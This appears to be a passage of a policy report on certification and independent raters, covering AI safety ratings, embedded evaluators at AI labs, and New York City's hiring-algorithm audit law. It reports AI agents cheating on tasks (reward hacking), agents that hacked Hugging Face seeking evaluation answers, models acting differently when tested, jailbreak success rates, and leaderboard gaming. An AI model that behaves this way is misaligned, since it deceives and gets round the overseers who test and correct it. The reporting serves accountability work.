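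In Shapiro and Vu's model, inaccurate certification can earn sellers more than accurate certification only if buyers especially dislike getting lower quality than they expected. If buyers care only about average quality, accurate certification earns sellers more. The students' behaviour fits the first case better, but sellers may also have been able to charge more because buyers had different beliefs about the same certificate.

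The experiment did not test whether it matters who pays the rater, because the errors were random and did not favour paying customers. But it gives a reason to doubt that an industry left to choose its own rater will demand accurate ratings. Companies selling similar products may do better with a vague or unreliable badge, even if none of them can influence who gets it.

### Ways to make raters more independent

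Several funding and oversight arrangements can reduce a rater's dependence on the firms it judges:

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | The rater has to satisfy people who use its ratings | Subscriptions | People can share ratings without paying |
| Members fund a non-profit | No manufacturer can threaten its income | Buying and testing products | It can test only some products |
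| Insurers pay | Insurers save money when products cause less harm | Laboratories and staff, ultimately paid for through premiums | Insurers have little reason to study harms they do not cover |
| Accreditation | A higher body can remove bad raters | Inspections and fees | It may check qualifications and neglect actual verdicts |
| Random assignment with pooled fees | Firms cannot shop for a lenient rater | Central administration and proper audit fees | It needs repeat checks to prevent bribery and careless work |

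Buyers do not always want accuracy either. A pension fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can benefit from generous ratings, because they give it more bonds to choose from. Buyer-paid ratings also help the public less if only subscribers can see them.

Consumer Reports reduces these problems by relying on many members and donors. It buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising, so it can meet all four conditions of independence when it rates a toaster. But buying the toaster does not reveal how the factory treats its workers, and Consumer Reports cannot afford to test every product. It also earns commissions when readers buy through some of its links, which gives it a small incentive to encourage purchases.

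Insurer funding works well for IIHS because insurers pay for many crash injuries and repairs. The same model would have done little for TRUSTe's users, since insurers rarely pay when a website sells someone's email address.

The Gujarat auditors who falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant were already accredited. A stronger form of accreditation would examine auditors' work as well as their credentials. In 2002 Congress created a board that can investigate and fine the auditors of US public companies, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Accreditation bodies may also charge the certifiers they approve, which gives them the same conflict of interest.

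Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and requiring them to publish complaints about the firms they certify. Liability would give a certifier a reason to refuse a risky customer. It would also raise the price of certification, and some certifiers might respond by promising less.

Random assignment has the best experimental support, though it was tested as part of the Gujarat package. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. Random assignment suits work that many auditors can do equally well. A financial auditor may need a year to learn a company's books, so the assignment would have to last longer.

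Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and set fees in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). But by 2019 it still had no independent engineers repeating measurements at the plants. The experiment never tested the scheme without those checks, so we can't judge how well Gujarat's version works from the experiment's 80% cut in false reports. Officials in two other states considered similar schemes but kept letting firms certify their own compliance.

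India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. The rules require random assignment of auditors, although another clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The ministry left fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for paying auditors from a central pool instead of having firms pay them directly. Without such a pool, a factory that cannot choose its auditor could still try to influence the audit by delaying payment or offering more.

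## Independent ratings of AI models, products and developers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the carmaker's permission. An AI rater can similarly open an ordinary chatbot account and try to provoke bad answers. But an account does not reveal how the developer trained the model, which faults its staff already know about, or what an unreleased version can do. The rater needs the developer's cooperation to learn these things, and the developer can attach conditions.

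Some raters judge the model, which is the trained system itself. Others judge the developer, or the product people use, which adds an interface, filters and settings to a model. A good grade for a model is weak evidence about a product built on it. For instance, the maker of a homework app can instruct a well-behaved model to act like a flirtatious friend.

### Ratings of products

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit best known for telling parents which films suit which ages, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its experts test widely used AI products by hand, trying ordinary requests, provocations, long conversations and situations a teenager might bring up. The institute plans to turn this work into repeatable automated tests.

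In 2026 the institute rated both Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and the AI features of Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children. It rated Anthropic's Claude, an assistant meant for adults, a "moderate risk" for teenagers. It gave mental-health apps no single grade because the risk varied from app to app. Parents may find the Google grade hard to use because the institute also describes the AI features as unavoidable, so they would have to move their children to a different search engine.

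The institute's reviewers can use ordinary accounts, so a company would struggle to keep them out. But Common Sense Media has ties to companies in the industry. In 2024 it partnered with OpenAI to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families.

Consumer Reports has tested AI products for narrower faults. In 2025 it tried to clone a person's voice from a public recording with six voice-cloning products. Four had no effective barrier; users only had to confirm that they had the right to copy the voice. The other two made cloning harder, which shows that safeguards are possible.

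### Ratings of models

MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI companies, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. AILuminate sends a model 12,000 hidden prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and other AI models judge the replies.

The AILuminate grade depends on how often a model gives unsafe replies compared with a reference system built from open models. A "good" model gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe replies as the reference, and a "very good" one gives fewer than half as many. An "excellent" model gives unsafe replies less than 0.1% of the time, which no model achieved in the first round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good" and GPT-4o "good", but their developers have since replaced both.

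Newer rankings cover agents, which can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of safety tests called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the scores as percentages, with no overall grade.

One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

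Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The developer's name alone would be a poor guide to a model's cheating rate, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

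Gray Swan also pays the public to attack models. In a competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 2.8% of attempts worked, but because attackers could keep trying, they succeeded more than 157,000 times.

Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the effect of repetition more directly. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes Arena's 3 December ranking of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times, in a sandbox with no internet connection.

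The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The best, Inkling 2 Small, complied in 3.6% and the worst, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in 44.2%. Over five tries, the MiniMax model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each try had been an independent 44.2% chance, the figure would have been about 95%:

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95

The MiniMax model therefore refused some requests consistently, and repetition helped mainly with the others. Arena also found that 29.5% of the time a model refused only after taking an action. A test of only the final reply would have counted those cases as safe. Arena has not yet ranked closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way, so buyers cannot use the ranking to compare them with open models.

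*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index meant to help users choose a model. The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed. It measures both how often a model refuses dangerous requests and how often it answers harmless ones, because a model could get a perfect score on the first measure by refusing everything.

The research organisation FAR.AI uses a scale that is easier to interpret. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it would cost an attacker to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break them. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

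### Ratings of developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment and plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its control plans.

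The panel relies on public documents and on companies' answers to a survey. When asked about outside testing in the July 2025 survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes and three private groups. The list is useful, but reviewers cannot tell from it how thorough the tests were. The Future of Life Institute does not depend on AI companies for money, but it has strong views about them. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

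Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and for explaining how websites can opt out. A company could earn this point even if its crawler ignored the opt-out, because the point is for disclosure. In December 2025 the average score was 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

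The ratings of products, models and developers differ in who pays for them and how much the rater can see:

| Rating | What it judges | Scale | Who pays | What the rater can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Products | Risk levels | A non-profit with donors and partners | What a user sees |
| Consumer Reports | Products | Findings on particular faults | Mainly members and donors | What a user sees |
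| AILuminate | Models | Five grades, poor to excellent | A consortium that includes AI companies | Replies to hidden prompts |
| Gray Swan | Models | Percentages | A company that sells AI security | Replies and actions in its own tests |
| Arena | Models | Rankings and percentages | A company that sells evaluations to developers | Users' votes, replies and actions |
| AI Safety Index | Developers | A to F | A non-profit with donors | Public documents and survey answers |
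| Transparency Index | Developers | 0 to 100 | A university | Public documents and companies' disclosures |

None of these raters needs a developer's permission to publish a bad result, but commercial ties can still matter. Gray Swan's tracker includes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model that carries the name of Gray Swan's product, Cygnet, so Gray Swan has a stake in at least one of the scores.

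### Gaming a public leaderboard

For its best-known ranking, Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could try many variants and publish only the best result. Suppose 27 variants each have a true score of 1,300, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score will be about 1,320 on average, while a rival that submits one equally good model can expect 1,300.

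Arena disputed parts of the study and replied that any developer could test models before release. It also argued that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. New votes would remove the luck, but the developer would still have learned which style voters prefer. Answers in that style may be longer or more flattering without being more accurate.

Hidden tests are harder to prepare for. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and AILuminate's official prompts are also secret. But outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are fair.

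AI agents can also cheat on a test without the developer's help. According to InternetUA, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that testing finished models is not enough. The attack happened during development, long before outsiders would normally see a model. The paper also says that the danger depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model that its staff run. An outsider can examine these procedures only from inside the company.

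### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, had started. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

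On 5 November, METR published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

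Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for commercial reasons.

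In March, redactions made under the same right had kept much less useful information from readers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its AI might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged that none hid anything that would have significantly improved the public's understanding. How much readers lose therefore depends on the subject, and the loss may be greatest where outside scrutiny would be most useful.

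METR's access has still given the public information it would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

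In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit a firm.

METR is more financially independent. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. The objection about friendships still applies, because few people have the expertise for this work without knowing anyone at the leading companies.

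### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for four groups:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
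- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo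 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

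The agreements differ in what evaluators may publish:

| Evaluator | What it may publish | What the company may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits, including the effect of redactions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
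| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings from their own assessments | Confidential information; OpenAI may also ask for a delay |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing something an employee said, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public cannot read, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

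The most serious restriction is on what Transluce can say publicly about internal models. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its developers, it could tell the board committee but not the public. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that such models can cause harm long before release.

Neither company's programme fully meets the four conditions of independence:

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
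|---|---|---|
| Choice | Not met: Anthropic invited METR | Not met: OpenAI chose the groups and must approve Transluce's staff |
| Payment | Largely met: no fee, but free use of models | Largely met for Transluce, which takes no fee but uses OpenAI's computers; less clear for Goodfire |
| Evidence | Partly met: broad access, which Anthropic can withdraw | Partly met: narrower access, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
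| Publication | Partly met: no veto, but wide redaction | Partly met: Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce cannot report on internal models |

Goodfire is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent assessment.

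### Proposals for stronger outside testing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way to keep its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Both companies chose their own examiners, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

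Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent body in July. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers under a government regulator. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

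FINRA depends on fees from the firms it supervises, but those firms cannot switch to a more lenient supervisor. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can demand their records, fine them and expel them. An AI body without those powers would resemble FINRA only in its funding. Even with these powers, FINRA has sometimes failed badly. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that it had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud.

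Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, surveyed this bill and other proposals in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would authorise private organisations to certify models, create a single testing body, or have a government agency approve models before release.

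CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, could have had that effect because it would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries. Supporters wanted to give companies a reason to seek certification. But in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, liability did far more than information to keep sellers honest, so users could lose more from weaker liability than they gained from a certificate.

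Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. CDT also stresses that experts still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to. A law that made today's tests compulsory could therefore give bad ones official status. Requiring access and publication instead would avoid much of that problem, because evaluators could replace a test without waiting for lawmakers.

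### Whether AI ratings have changed anything

Stanford's Transparency Index offers the clearest sign that a public AI rating can affect developers. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second round, the researchers asked developers for reports, and each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 points. The average score then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had revised the questions. The index does not measure whether the companies' models became safer.

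Evaluators who give a developer detailed findings seem to get a more direct response. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with their discussions. In 2025, US government testers found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that let an attack succeed about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

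OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models. The public cannot easily check this, because it rarely sees what a company would have released without the assessment.

There is no good evidence yet that AI safety ratings affect what buyers choose. No published study appears to have measured whether parents turned away from Grok after its "unacceptable" grade, or whether businesses avoid models that cheat in Gray Swan's tests. Accuracy scores steered people away from bad AI systems in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, but real buyers would have to look for a rating themselves. A rater could test the effect by reviewing a group of similar apps, publishing the grades for a random half first, and comparing downloads between the two halves.

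## New York City's hiring-tool law, where all three mechanisms were tried on AI

New York City made an outside check compulsory for AI software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, whereas most AI ratings exist because a rater chose to publish them. The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

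The law defines "automated employment decision tools", the software it covers. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check every year how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. People can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) about an employer that skips any of these steps, and the penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

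Lawmakers hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then look for fairer tools. But the employer chooses which tool to buy, even though applicants bear the harm if it is biased. The law doesn't require employers to offer a human review instead, so the only option for an applicant who dislikes an audit result is often not to apply.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

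The law applies to tools that use AI or statistical methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets that second condition if the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies solely on the output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
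- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

Suppose two companies interview every applicant, set them a written test and score their CVs with the same software. Company A gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each. The law covers company A because the score counts for more than any other criterion. Company B gives each criterion a third of the weight, so the law doesn't require it to have the software audited or to notify applicants.

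The rule gives employers a reason to rely less on software. If company A cut the score's weight to a third, a biased score would do less damage. But company A could also keep hiring as before and describe the process differently. That would be hard to detect, because the weight a manager gives to a score leaves little evidence, unlike pesticide on a carrot, which an inspector can test for. The employer is the first to decide whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

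In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 had posted both.

The 95% of employers with no audit online may not all have broken the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed notices that employers sent by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are violating the law.

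Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is a weaker guide to hiring in shops or warehouses.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that does best:

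impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination above 0.8 or none below it. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish it, keep using the tool and still comply, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

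That risk gives employers a reason to hide bad results. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

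Only nine of the 386 ratios in the collected audits were below 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The law formally requires employers to publish audits, but applicants have as much trouble interpreting a missing audit as diners in Maricopa County had interpreting a missing restaurant grade.

A larger collection of audits looks less favourable. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

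Low ratios can also arise by chance in small groups. DCWP's rule includes a hypothetical audit in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The tool gave high scores to three of the 12 Asian women, or 25%, compared with 75% for the best-scoring group. Three more high scores would have doubled the ratio to 0.67.

To limit this problem, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in Wright and colleagues' sample omitted 20% of ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups. The audits are therefore least informative for the applicants who also have the fewest peers to compare experiences with.

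### How an audit can miss bias

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.9 for women. The tool also selects eight of another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 are women, the tool selected 53 of 140 women, or 38%, and the true ratio is 0.76.

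The audit must state that it left out 40 people, but it does not have to report how many of them the tool selected. If all 40 were women, the tool could have selected anywhere from 45 to 85 of the 140 women. Their selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 121% of the men's rate, and the published ratio would still be 0.9.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. The researchers repeated the calculation above for every audit that gave the number of people whose data was missing. In the extreme case, where all of those people belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they were instead divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%. These are possible violations of the four-fifths rule, and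 the true number may be much lower.

The rule allows an audit to use "test data" instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few real cases for a meaningful audit, and 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. In some of these audits, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so such an audit would give a good result however biased the real tool was.

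Even real data may come from other companies. Employers that use the same tool can share an audit, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set different pass marks. For tools that give scores, the audit compares only the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1, which means the audit shows no gap. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

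Despite these gaps, some companies presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays them.

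### Complaints that did not reach the city

On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice. Applicants can recognize a harm only if they know that software scored them, and many would learn this only from the notice. An employer that ignores the law and sends no notice is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that sends a faulty notice.

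The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the audit in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". They made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of the bias audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

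Few real complaints arrived, and DCWP had not investigated why. It reviewed 32 companies that researchers had identified as publishing audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law. DLA Piper notes that DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

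All 32 companies had published something, so they had at least tried to comply. The review could not show how many other employers should have published an audit but had not.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including promises to train staff, track complaints properly and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

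DCWP's shortage of staff is a fair reason to set priorities, but the agency's first argument is weak. Most calls were misdirected and employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, so DCWP would have seen little evidence of violations even if they were common.

### What better enforcement could fix

Some of these failures came from a lack of effort, and DCWP could correct them under the existing law. Others would remain even if it answered every call and checked every audit:

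| Problem | Type of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints do not reach DCWP | Effort | Train helpline staff and track each complaint |
| DCWP misses faults in published audits | Effort | Use the workbook and technical experts |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Design | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the score gets |
| Nobody has a full list of audits | Design | Make employers register an audit before using a tool |
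| A tool with any impact ratio is acceptable | Design | Set a minimum or require action after a bad result |
| Missing data can hide bias | Design | Report how the tool treated people of unknown sex or race |

Wright and colleagues consider the change to the law's coverage the most important. That change may not need a new law, because DCWP wrote the three-part test itself and could probably amend it. A minimum ratio would be riskier on its own, because it would punish some employers for chance results in small groups and give employers with bad results another reason to claim an exemption.

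Researchers and state auditors disagree about why DCWP waited for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, which would be a flaw in the law's design. The Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP's reply supports the Comptroller's conclusion, since the agency cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of legal power.

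The department has since gained more resources and a more aggressive leader. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions as early priorities. By October, Levine was promising to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools. But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public.

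The department has been far more successful against an older kind of abuse in hiring. DCWP won an order requiring CMP Employment Agency to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 to customers for charging illegal upfront fees. A jobseeker who pays a fee knows how much it was and who took it, but one rejected by software may know only that they didn't get an interview.

Local Law 144 does not let applicants sue. In October 2026 the mayor announced a bill that would allow lawsuits over unfair business practices (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it would apply to hiring tools. Even if it did, applicants would have to find out that an employer had used one.

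Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. That removes any bias the software introduced, but the people who replace it may be more or less biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. To judge the hiring law, researchers would also need results for rejected applicants, including those who applied to employers that use no software.

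## Experiments on whether certification labels change trust in AI

New York City's hiring law gives job applicants a table of impact ratios to interpret. A certification label is much simpler, because it shows only that someone checked the software and that it passed. Researchers have tested whether such labels make people trust AI more, and some found clear increases while others found none.

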